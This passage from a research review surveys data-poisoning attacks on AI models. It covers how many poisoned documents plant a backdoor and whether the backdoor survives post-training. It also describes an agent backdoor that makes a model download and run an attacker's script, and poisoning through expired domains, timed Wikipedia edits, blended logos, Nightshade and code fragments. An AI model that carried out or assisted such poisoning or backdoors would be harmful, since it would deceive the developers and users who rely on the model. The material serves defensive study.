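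This calculation treats a comment as equivalent to one of Souly and colleagues' documents. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. An attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus to match the documents' total of 420,000 tokens.

The required amount may also grow with the corpus. Graf and colleagues trained models on planted claims at rates as low as 0.001% of tokens, which would be 59 million tokens in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. The table shows how much the answer depends on this assumption.

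| Amount of poison assumed necessary | Comments in the corpus | Comments posted | Crawled pages tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents of any length | 250 | 6,300 | 190,000 |
| As many tokens as in those 250 documents | 8,400 | 210,000 | 6.2 million |
| 0.001% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens | 1.2 million | 30 million | 880 million |

According to DFRLab, each monthly Common Crawl release contains roughly 2 billion pages. If 3.4% of them have comments, that is about 68 million pages, of which about 15 million would accept a post without an account. There are enough pages for the first two rows of the table, at least before accounting for spam filters and moderators. The third row would require posting on nearly half of all pages with comments.

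No experiment has settled which row is closest to the truth. Souly and colleagues suspect that the effect of poisoning depends on how many separate times the model is adjusted on poisoned data. If so, the number of documents could matter more than their length. But their result concerns a backdoor, and it doesn't show how many comments praising one aircraft manufacturer over another would outweigh everything else the corpus contains about both companies.

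## How much poison pretraining takes, and whether later training removes it

Poisoned text in a pretraining corpus matters only if the model learns from it and keeps what it learned through post-training. The evidence on both points comes mainly from experiments in which researchers poisoned their own data and trained models on it from scratch. They have taught models to produce gibberish, favour certain products and output a malicious computer command, and these behaviours took very different amounts of poison.

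### The experiment behind the figure of 250

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight, an amount called "Chinchilla-optimal" after a study of how to get the best model from a fixed budget of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text, which varied the amount of clean data without changing the model's size. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in training. They ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 runs.

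A poisoned document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger, and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the team added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured how much the perplexity of the output rose. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down. By the end of training, 250 poisoned documents had produced a rise of more than 200 at every model size, while 100, the next smaller number the team tested, had failed to plant the backdoor.

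The 250 documents, at 1,680 tokens each, held 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion. If the attack had required 0.0035% at both sizes, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 9.1 million tokens, or some 5,400 documents.

### Whether the count or the rate decides

To check that the result was not limited to gibberish, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. The backdoor's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, almost regardless of the rate.

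The timing of the poison during pretraining also made little difference. The team inserted batches made up entirely of poison about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through, and just before the end. With the same learning rate (the setting that controls how far each adjustment moves the weights), about four batches of 1,024 examples were enough each time. That is roughly 4,100 examples, far more than 250, but packing the poison into so few batches probably made each example less effective.

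Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The team fitted this formula to the results:

s ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

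Here s is the attack success rate, n is the size of the training set and k is the number of poisoned examples. As k grows, 0.86^k shrinks towards zero, and the influence of n shrinks with it. By this formula, reaching an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The team cautions that other formulas could fit the same data.

GPT-3.5-turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to learn the switch to German with a success rate above 80%, again across a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. The learning rate mattered much more than dataset size. In sets of 1,000 examples, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. In a different fine-tuning experiment, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples can strengthen the poison's effect.

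The attacks above are all backdoors. A planted preference between two well-known companies also has to compete with the rest of the corpus. Graf and colleagues tested this by training five models, of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on web text with planted questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They compared the probabilities each model gave to pairs of answers that differed only in which company they favoured. Models trained without the planted text chose the favoured company 52% to 55% of the time.

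The team set the poison as a share of the training text and trained every model on about 40 tokens per weight, so a larger model got more poison at the same rate. The results suggest that the number of poisoned tokens mattered here too. The 65-million-weight model at a rate of 0.01% and the 709-million-weight model at 0.001% each trained on roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points. At ten times those rates, each trained on about 2.7 million poisoned tokens, and the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. In both comparisons, the larger model trained on about eleven times as much clean text, with little effect on the result.

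The test may have made it easier for the poison to work. The team questioned each of these models in the same format as the planted text, a transcript between a user and an assistant. Ordinary articles about aircraft makers rarely take that form, so there may have been little other training text to counter the planted answers in the only format the team tested.

### A theory of general damage

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, approach the question mathematically. They study general damage, meaning how much worse a model predicts clean text when a share ε of its training data is bad:

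Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1

In their own training runs, the damage Δ was roughly proportional to ε^a, where ε is the amount of poison and the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and length of training. The simplest theory predicts an exponent of 2, so halving the poison should cut the damage to a quarter. In this theory, a well-trained model is like a ball at the bottom of a smooth bowl, and the damage is the ball's height above the bottom. Poison moves the ball sideways by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom the height rises with the square of that distance.

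To find out what could produce other exponents, Halder and colleagues solved a much simpler learner exactly. It estimates many separate quantities, and each training example carries information about only one of them. Some clean examples have extreme values that are rare but informative. The learner cuts off values above a limit τ. A higher limit preserves more of that information but also gives each poisoned example more influence.

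The effect of the poison then depends on how much data there is for each quantity:

- When data is scarce, most quantities receive no poison at all. Any that do are badly wrong, because they have too few clean examples to outweigh it. The poison rate acts as the chance of being hit, and the added error is proportional to ετ².
- When data is ample, every quantity receives many clean examples and some poisoned ones. The poison shifts each estimate slightly, by an amount proportional to ετ, and the added error is proportional to (ετ)².

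The best limit τ balances this error against the information lost by cutting off extreme values. Suppose the chance of a value above t is t^(−q). With scarce data, the loss from the cut-off is proportional to τ^(−q). Setting τ^(−q) equal to ετ², where ε is the poison rate, gives τ = ε^(−1/(q+2)) and damage proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). With ample data, the same steps give damage proportional to ε^(2−2/q). If q is 2, reducing the poison rate to a hundredth of its value reduces the damage to a tenth when data is scarce and to a hundredth when it is ample.

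The theory doesn't establish when a backdoor depends on the count and when it depends on the rate, because it doesn't model triggers and the damage depends on the rate in both of its cases. Still, the scarce case resembles a backdoor, since clean text contains almost no information about what should follow the trigger. The ample case resembles a false claim about a much-discussed subject. If the comparison holds, more clean text would barely help against the backdoor, and would help against the false claim only if it covered the same subject. Halder and colleagues leave open how their simple learner relates to real language models.

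### What survives post-training

Most people use a model only after post-training. The first team to test whether poison from pretraining lasts that long was Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, which first appeared in 2024. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, was poison. Instruction tuning and preference training on clean data followed. The team tried to plant four behaviours, one at a time:

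- Gibberish after a trigger survived, in up to 100% of responses.
- Repeating the prompt after a trigger, which could expose a company's private instructions, also survived. Models with more than a billion weights leaked more this way than clean models did under a handcrafted attack.
- A preference for one product, or belief in a false fact, survived as a consistent shift in the model's answers. This attack had no trigger.
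- Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger did not work. Safety training was not the reason, because the models had never learned to give coherent harmful answers in the first place.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues then lowered the amount of poison for the gibberish attack. It clearly survived post-training at a rate of 0.001%, or one million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. This fits the later experiment by Souly and colleagues, in which 168,000 tokens (100 documents) failed and 420,000 tokens (250 documents) succeeded. Souly's team never put its 250-document models through post-training, so the earlier result is better evidence that a gibberish backdoor would last.

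Further training on clean text weakens some backdoors. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the switch to German slowly became less reliable. In one run, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the last. The team had mixed in the poison in three different ways, and all three produced backdoors with a success rate of nearly 100%. These backdoors faded at different speeds, and the team could not explain why.

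The backdoor also became more precise. Just after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched languages in response to a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training almost eliminated these false activations, while the real trigger still worked some of the time. A tester guessing at triggers would then find fewer similar phrases that hint at the real one.

In fine-tuning, clean data was more effective. When the poison came first, then training on 100,000 clean examples brought the Llama backdoor's success rate close to zero. Training poisoned models directly against the payload, with German questions answered in English, took fewer examples. Between 50 and 100 considerably weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 brought its success rate in Pythia almost to zero.

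The team chose those examples because it knew the payload. A developer facing an unknown backdoor would not know to train against German. Ordinary safety training covers some payloads, such as compliance with harmful requests, but few developers would have a reason to train against a preference between two car makers.

### A backdoor in an agent

An agent is a model that can act on a computer, so a planted behaviour can cause harmful actions as well as bad answers. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* trained models to turn users' requests into commands. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time without changing the model again.

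The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb with 0.1% poison. They then post-trained the models on clean data, using instruction tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks.

They tested two kinds of trigger. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could easily appear in a victim's own request. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters that an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads. The table shows the results after all three stages of post-training, averaged over three training runs, with the range in brackets.

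| Trigger | Model size | At least one success in 32 tries | Success per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

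The researchers mainly report the share of prompts that produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries, because an attacker may get many chances and needs only one success. The success rate per try better reflects what happens when a user makes a single request. For the 1.7-billion-weight model, that rate was 10.9%. If every try had the same chance of success, about 97% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 tries. The actual figure was 51.9%, so the successes were concentrated in certain prompts and certain training runs.

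Post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. For the largest model with the ordinary trigger, the figure for 32 tries was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It was only 30.2% before post-training, because the base model had not yet learned the format of requests to an agent. Instruction tuning raised the figure by teaching the model that format.

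Standard tests would have missed the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Without the trigger, they produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples, and clean models never produced it. The ordinary trigger also worked equally well with file paths absent from the poison, so a developer could not block it with a list of the paths in the training data.

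The form of the poison made a large difference. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's figure for 32 tries was 92.7% when the documents stated the link between trigger and payload as a rule, and 3.2% when they demonstrated it in sample conversations. The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding, which later conversations can overwrite, while a rule becomes knowledge that nothing in clean post-training corrects. They did not test this explanation separately.

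### Why two experiments found opposite trends

In the agent experiment, larger models were more vulnerable after post-training. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they instruction-tuned their models on clean conversations and measured the planted preferences again. The table gives the results at a poison rate of 0.1%, as percentage points above a clean model of the same size.

| Model size | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift afterwards | Share kept |
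|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The larger models kept less even though they had been trained on more poison. The trend also holds when the amounts are about equal. After about 2.7 million poisoned tokens, the 65-million-weight model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, while the 709-million-weight model kept 2.7 of its 17.6. The test used only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

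The payload is one possible explanation. Clean post-training never contained the malicious command's trigger, so it would have done little to change the model's response to it. A planted preference has no trigger, so tuning that changes how a model answers questions in general can also change its comparisons. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted similar preferences that lasted through both instruction tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion weights. They saw no clear pattern by model size.

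The format of the poison explains the strength of the agent backdoor better than it explains the trend with model size. Graf and colleagues used only questions and answers, which are closer to demonstrations than to stated rules. But the demonstrations in *Agentic Backdoors* also worked better on larger models. The figures with the ordinary trigger were all low, at 0.0%, 0.3% and 3.2%. When Graf's team removed the speaker labels from its planted text, the shift before tuning was about the same, and none of it remained in the largest model after tuning.

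The agent figures rise with size whether the researchers count one try or 32, so the measure of success does not reverse the trend either. But the choice of measure does affect what "persistence" means. Graf's team compared the effect after tuning with the effect before it, which would make little sense for the agents, whose backdoor was weakest before tuning.

The effects of model size and amount of training are harder to separate. The two experiments barely overlap in model size, so the trend could change direction somewhere above a billion weights. Every agent model was also trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which gave the smallest about 167 tokens per weight and the largest only 25. Graf's models all had about 40. Larger agent models may seem more vulnerable to poisoning partly because they had less clean text per weight.

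Souly and colleagues also cite a result suggesting that larger models are more vulnerable. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models retained backdoors better during safety training, but the team had planted those backdoors by fine-tuning. A direct test would plant both a preference and a malicious command in the same set of models, then give every model the same post-training. Until someone runs it, the safest reading is that persistence depends on the behaviour planted, and that neither trend reliably predicts the results for models hundreds of times larger.

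### How far the figure of 250 carries

The agent experiment included a direct test of 250 documents with a more complicated payload. The success rate was zero in all five runs, one for each of the three model sizes with the ordinary trigger and one for each of the two smaller sizes with the rare trigger.

This comparison is a little unfair, because the agent documents were short. Their share of the corpus implies about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held only 50,000 tokens, about an eighth of the amount in the gibberish experiment. The runs with 2,500 documents are a closer match, at about 500,000 tokens. In the 4-billion-weight model, that amount made the rare trigger work at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% when the model was trained with the full 0.1% of poison. The success rate per try with 2,500 documents was 0.07%. The malicious command therefore rarely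 worked, even with an amount of poisoned text similar to the amount that reliably planted gibberish.

Results with 50,000 poisoned documents do not show whether this backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus. With the rare trigger, the final figures for 32 tries were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure came from a single run, and the corpora differed in size. Repeated runs at the full poisoning rate varied several-fold, so chance could account for much of the difference between models.

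For a full-sized corpus, it matters a great deal whether success depends on the number of poisoned tokens or on their share of the data. The agent backdoor worked well with 100 million poisoned tokens, which were 0.1% of the data. If success depends on the number, 100 million might also be enough for a corpus like Olmo 3's, but if it depends on the share, the attacker would need 5.9 billion. Either amount is far larger than 420,000 tokens, and all of it would have to get past the crawlers, extractors and filters.

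The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple behaviour. Gibberish needs no correct content, and the researchers checked for it before post-training. A larger corpus probably gives little protection against a simple backdoor, but 250 documents may not be enough to plant a false belief or take over an agent. None of these experiments included a mid-training stage like Olmo 3's, and *Agentic Backdoors* lists the effect of such a stage as an open question.

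### Planting a behaviour that is absent from the data

In all of these experiments, someone with enough time could have searched the corpus for the planted behaviour. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) used what they call indirect data poisoning to make models learn a secret response to a secret prompt, even though neither appeared in the training data.

Poisoned text can teach a model a secret response to a particular prompt even if neither appears in the text, because training adjusts the same weights for every text. A passage about one thing can change how the model handles another, and with enough calculation someone can look for passages that have a particular side effect. Bouaziz and colleagues crafted such passages using gradients, which measure how a small change in one part of a calculation would affect the result. As an analogy, a gardening assistant might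 learn to answer a question about violet wheelbarrows with a rhyme from pages that contain neither wheelbarrows nor rhymes.

The team pretrained language models from scratch on data in which less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned. The models learned the secret without doing worse on standard benchmarks. A statistical test detected the secret with a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁵, which means that a model not trained on the poisoned data would have less than one chance in 10⁵⁵ of matching the secret responses that closely.

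Bouaziz and colleagues present the method mainly as a way for dataset owners to prove that someone trained a model on their data. Developers try to stop models from reciting their training data, which makes it harder to trace a dataset by looking for copied passages. A secret response avoids that problem because it was never in the data.

An attacker could use the same approach to hide a payload from anyone searching the corpus for it. The Terminator experiment also produced a trigger and payload that were missing from the training examples, but the model there generalised from a story it had already learned, whereas this approach works with an arbitrary secret. However, if the poisoning rate had to stay at 0.005%, a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would need about 300 million poisoned tokens, roughly 700 times as many as the 250 documents contained.

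## Manipulated datasets

Poison on an ordinary web page has to get past crawlers, extractors and filters. An attacker can avoid most of these by tampering with a dataset that developers already download by name. The dataset's makers may have checked it well, but developers don't always receive what was checked. Some datasets are only lists of links, and the files behind the links can change. Others are snapshots of a site that anyone can edit, taken at times an outsider can predict. People also modify datasets and republish them.

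### Links whose contents change

Each entry in LAION-400M, a dataset for training image models, pairs a picture's web address with a caption taken from the page where the picture appeared. Maintainers of such datasets don't distribute the pictures because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users download them from the original websites, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list. If a site has a new owner by then, that owner controls which picture users get. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainers and the users see different things at the same address.

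Website owners lease their domain names, and anyone can lease a name once it has expired. The team looked for expired domains in ten image datasets and checked what they would cost. The table lists five of the datasets, and its last column shows whether the maintainers provide an exact hash of every picture. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and any change to the file changes the code.

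| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images a buyer could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month | Exact hashes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 | Yes |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 | Added after the warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 | Added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 | Added after the warning |
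| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 | No |

In 2023, someone could have spent $60 on expired domains and controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures. Older datasets tend to contain more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, expired domains that cost less than $1,000 already accounted for 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the earliest domains had expired before its release.

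Buying a domain affects only people who download the pictures afterwards. To find out how many people still do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They served no pictures, so downloading programs skipped those entries. They counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, which ruled out ordinary web crawlers. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads.

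The buyer of a domain can change its pictures but not their captions, which are in the maintainers' list. Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing the pictures was enough to poison a model, using their own copy of LAION-400M and a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they chose 1,000 entries that mentioned the label and whose domains were for sale, and replaced all their pictures with one unrelated picture. This altered 0.00025% of the dataset per label, and the trained model gave the unrelated picture the chosen label in 60% of cases. In a second test, they put harmless pictures under captions marked as unsafe, and a safety filter that relied on the model misclassified 90% of those pictures. A check for duplicates might have caught both attacks, since each used the same picture a thousand times.

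Six datasets now come with exact hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and four of LAION's lists. Carlini's team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged, but it protects only people who turn it on. The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but only one in six of the popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. Three large collections released after the team's warning, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hashes.

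Maintainers sometimes have to change a dataset's list of links. LAION released a cleaned version of its largest collection, LAION-5B, after researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), the clean-up compared the list with more than 16 million hashes of known illegal content and removed 2,236 links. Nothing suggests that anyone added the material to affect a model. But a new list doesn't change the copies people downloaded earlier. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the original release is no longer available and that many of its links are dead. Two teams that both report training on LAION-5B may therefore have used different pictures.

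### Copies made at a predictable time

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live pages and offers developers complete copies instead. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but if the copying program reaches an article before then, the bad edit stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for an attack that exploits this.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" examined the copies that the English Wikipedia made of its articles twice a month. Each copy took nearly a day, and the program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could usually predict from public records, to within about 30 minutes, when it would reach a given article. About 32% of the edits that volunteers reversed had stayed up for more than an hour. From these figures, the researchers estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits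 would end up in the copy.

The team made no edits, so the 6.5% is a calculation from past records. It leaves out Wikipedia's limits on how fast people can edit and its bans on abusive users. At that rate, an attacker would need to make about 3,800 edits in a day to get 250 bad articles into one copy, which those limits would probably prevent. Putting a false claim in a few chosen articles is more realistic, especially as an attacker could repeat an edit after a volunteer removed it.

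Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets, because the program copies them faster and its timing varies less. Of the 35 other languages the team examined, 22 had a higher estimated success rate than English. The rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Developers of multilingual models also depend more on Wikipedia, since some languages have little other text.

Carlini and colleagues suggested two changes. The program could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of them from edits made at a random time. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Editors of the English edition catch about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability before the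 paper came out, but the paper reports no change to the copying process.

### Logos blended into training pictures

An attacker who publishes a dataset can alter as much of it as they like. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that wants people to see its logo. The company adds the logo to a set of attractive pictures and uploads them to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Other users then fine-tune their image generators on the pictures.

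The attack works because a generator learns to reproduce whatever keeps appearing in its training pictures, even if the captions never mention it. Jang and colleagues first showed this by fine-tuning SDXL, an open image generator, on pictures that all contained the same toy but had captions that didn't mention it. When the team asked the model for a cosy campfire scene, the toy appeared in every picture it generated.

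For the attack, the team used an image generator to find a spot where a logo would look natural, such as the front of a bag, and to redraw that spot with the logo in the style of the picture. They did not change the captions. They tested eight invented logos on a dataset of 3,000 pictures made with the image generator Midjourney and a dataset of 78 tarot cards. The table shows how often the logo appeared in new pictures from the fine-tuned SDXL. For the last column, the team added the logo only to pictures of backpacks and then asked the model for backpacks.

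| Share of training pictures altered | Midjourney set | Tarot set | Midjourney set, backpacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | – | 8.5% |
| 5% | – | – | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | – | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% | – |

Without a trigger, the attack needs a large share of the dataset. Even with a logo in every training picture, fewer than half of the pictures the model generated showed it. With "backpack" as a trigger, altering 150 of the 3,000 pictures worked about as well as altering all of them without a trigger. The trigger-free version therefore suits an attacker who controls the whole dataset, while one who contributes only a small part would do better with a trigger.

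A program counted the logos. The team showed people the logo and the pictures the program had flagged, and they agreed that the logo was there in 85% of cases. The team did not ask them about pictures in which the program had found nothing, so the true rates could be higher or lower than those in the table.

Human reviewers also checked the training pictures for tampering. Each saw 25 altered and 25 original pictures, one at a time, after being warned that an attacker might have manipulated some. They flagged few of the altered pictures, though they easily spotted logos that the team had simply pasted on. OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged the altered pictures about as often as the originals. The team had made tampering harder to spot by choosing visually complex pictures and dropping those in which the logo looked out of place, such as pictures of smooth snowfields.

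The fine-tuned models otherwise seemed normal. Their pictures matched the prompts almost as well as those from a model trained on the original set, scoring 0.313 compared with 0.314. The logo can also reach people who never downloaded the dataset. When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on pictures from a poisoned one, the second model's pictures also contained the logo.

### Wrong labels, and correct labels that mislead

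In the LAION experiment, the captions were right when the maintainers collected them and became wrong when the pictures changed. An attacker who supplies both the picture and the caption can submit a mismatched pair from the start. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) paired captions about dogs with pictures of cats. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs were enough to make image generators draw cats when asked for dogs.

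That is a small number for models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, but the poison competes only with examples on the same subject, as with the false medical articles. Shan and colleagues counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million pictures. More than 92% of the nouns were each used in the captions of less than 0.04% of the pictures. "Dragon" was used for 0.049%, or about 294,000 pictures. A developer who updates an existing model with a smaller, newer collection would have even fewer correct examples.

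Wrong labels are fairly easy to catch. A person would notice a cat labelled "dog" at a glance, and many dataset collectors already use a program to score how well each caption fits its picture, then discard the worst matches.

Clean-label poisoning, which uses examples that a human would judge correctly labelled, avoids both checks. For example, someone takes a picture of a dog captioned "dog" and changes the pixels so that a model processes it much as it would a picture of a cat. The model then learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of cats.

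Such a change can be hard to see and still have a large effect because many small shifts can combine. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours has 786,432 brightness values, each between 0 and 255. Suppose a model calculates a feature by multiplying each value by +1 or −1 and adding up the results. If someone shifts every value up or down by 2 at random, the shifts mostly cancel out, and the feature typically changes by about 1,800. If every shift matches the sign of its multiplier, the feature changes by about 1.6 million, almost 900 times as much. Real models calculate features in more complicated ways, but carefully chosen small changes add up in them too.

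Nightshade, the tool Shan's paper is named after, makes pictures of this kind. Fewer than 100 of them were enough to control what SDXL drew for a prompt, and 50 were likely to make it draw cows instead of cars. The damage also spread to related subjects, so poison aimed at "fantasy art" affected pictures of dragons too.

Image search is vulnerable to similar attacks. *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025) describes one against deep hashing, in which a model turns each picture into a short code so that software can find similar pictures quickly. The poisoned pictures keep their correct labels and look almost the same as the originals.

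### Owners who poison their own work

Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade as a tool for artists, film studios and publishers whose work ends up in training data without their consent. Owners can ask crawlers to stay away, but they can't enforce the request or check whether crawlers comply. Poisoned pictures would damage models trained by developers who ignore it. After the team attacked SDXL with 250 separate attacks, each aimed at a different prompt, the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures of anything.

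Nightshade differs from Glaze, an earlier tool that protects an artist's style from someone who fine-tunes a model on 10 to 20 of the artist's pictures. Glaze is designed for cases where most of those pictures are protected. Nightshade has to work when its images are a small part of a huge collection, and it damages the model for all of the model's users.

Developers can respond by filtering out altered pictures. The detection program in *LightShed* learned the pattern of Nightshade's changes from examples, which anyone can make because the tool is public. It recognised 99.98% of the pictures altered by Nightshade without flagging any clean ones. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) also found that the changes made by Glaze and Nightshade are subtle to the eye but can be detected consistently.

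A developer who discards every flagged picture keeps those pictures out of training, as their owners wanted. But LightShed can also remove the changes and restore a picture for training, which leaves its owner with no protection. The University of Cambridge reports that the researchers publicised the method partly to warn artists about this. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* reports that Glaze and Nightshade have had more than 8.8 million downloads, so many people may be relying on them.

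With code, an owner's changes must not break the program. In *Train in Vain* (April 2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues describe FunPoison, a method that inserts short fragments that run but don't affect the result. They applied it to 191 of the 1,908 functions in a widely used Java library, and the library still passed all 57,764 of its tests.

The team then fine-tuned coding models on 100,000 Java functions, with and without the fragments. The table shows the share of programming tasks that each model solved on its first try.

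| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | Clean data | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, HumanEval-X | 31% | 38% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, MBPP | 31% | 41% | 16% |
| CodeLlama-7B, HumanEval-X | 29% | 31% | 23% |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, HumanEval-X | 30% | 38% | 30% |

With 10% of the functions poisoned, three of these four results were worse than without fine-tuning, and the fourth showed no benefit. The damage to DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B was greater at poisoning rates of 50% and 100%, though the nominal 100% rate was actually about 80% because the remaining functions had no safe place for a fragment. For another small model, StarCoderBase-1B, poisoning 1% of the functions was enough to remove roughly all the gain from fine-tuning.

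The models seem to have learned to write the fragments themselves, but they wrote them badly. Xiao and colleagues report that 415 of 435 generated programs with one common type of fragment failed their tests. When the team placed the same fragments in code that never runs, a poison rate of 10% did no harm, and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B again solved 38% of the tasks. A model doesn't run its training data, so the difference must come from the text itself. A model trained on the second version may also have put its faulty fragments where they would never run.

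Filtering worked poorly against FunPoison. Activation clustering, which looks for unusual groups in a model's internal activity, caught 72% of the poisoned functions but also threw out 42% of the clean ones, so the poison rate fell only from 10% to 5.1%. Two methods designed for code left it at about 8%. Reformatting the code did not remove the effect, and CodeQL gave the same warnings for clean and poisoned code. GPT-4 successfully rewrote only 6% of 500 samples. Xiao and colleagues don't claim that the fragments are impossible to remove, and they did not test pretraining from scratch.

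An owner also needs a large share of the training set. At a 10% rate, 10,000 of the 100,000 functions contained fragments. A company whose code makes up most of a specialised dataset could reach that share, but the author of one small library could not.

Like Poison Fountain, FunPoison can hurt people who have done nothing wrong, because many open-source licences let anyone reuse the code. Xiao and colleagues advise against using FunPoison by default in collaborative open-source projects. They recommend that owners disclose the poisoning in the project's documentation and give authorised users a clean copy. However, someone who gets a single file through a larger collection may never see the disclosure, and programmers who reuse the file still have to read and maintain useless fragments.

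### Incidents on sites that share datasets

Documented attacks on shared datasets are much rarer than laboratory demonstrations. The clearest recent incident involved a malicious dataset, but it was an attack on the host's computers, not data poisoning. In July 2026, Hugging Face announced that attackers had broken into its systems. According to the company's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, its servers ran the attackers' code while processing the dataset. OpenAI later disclosed that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

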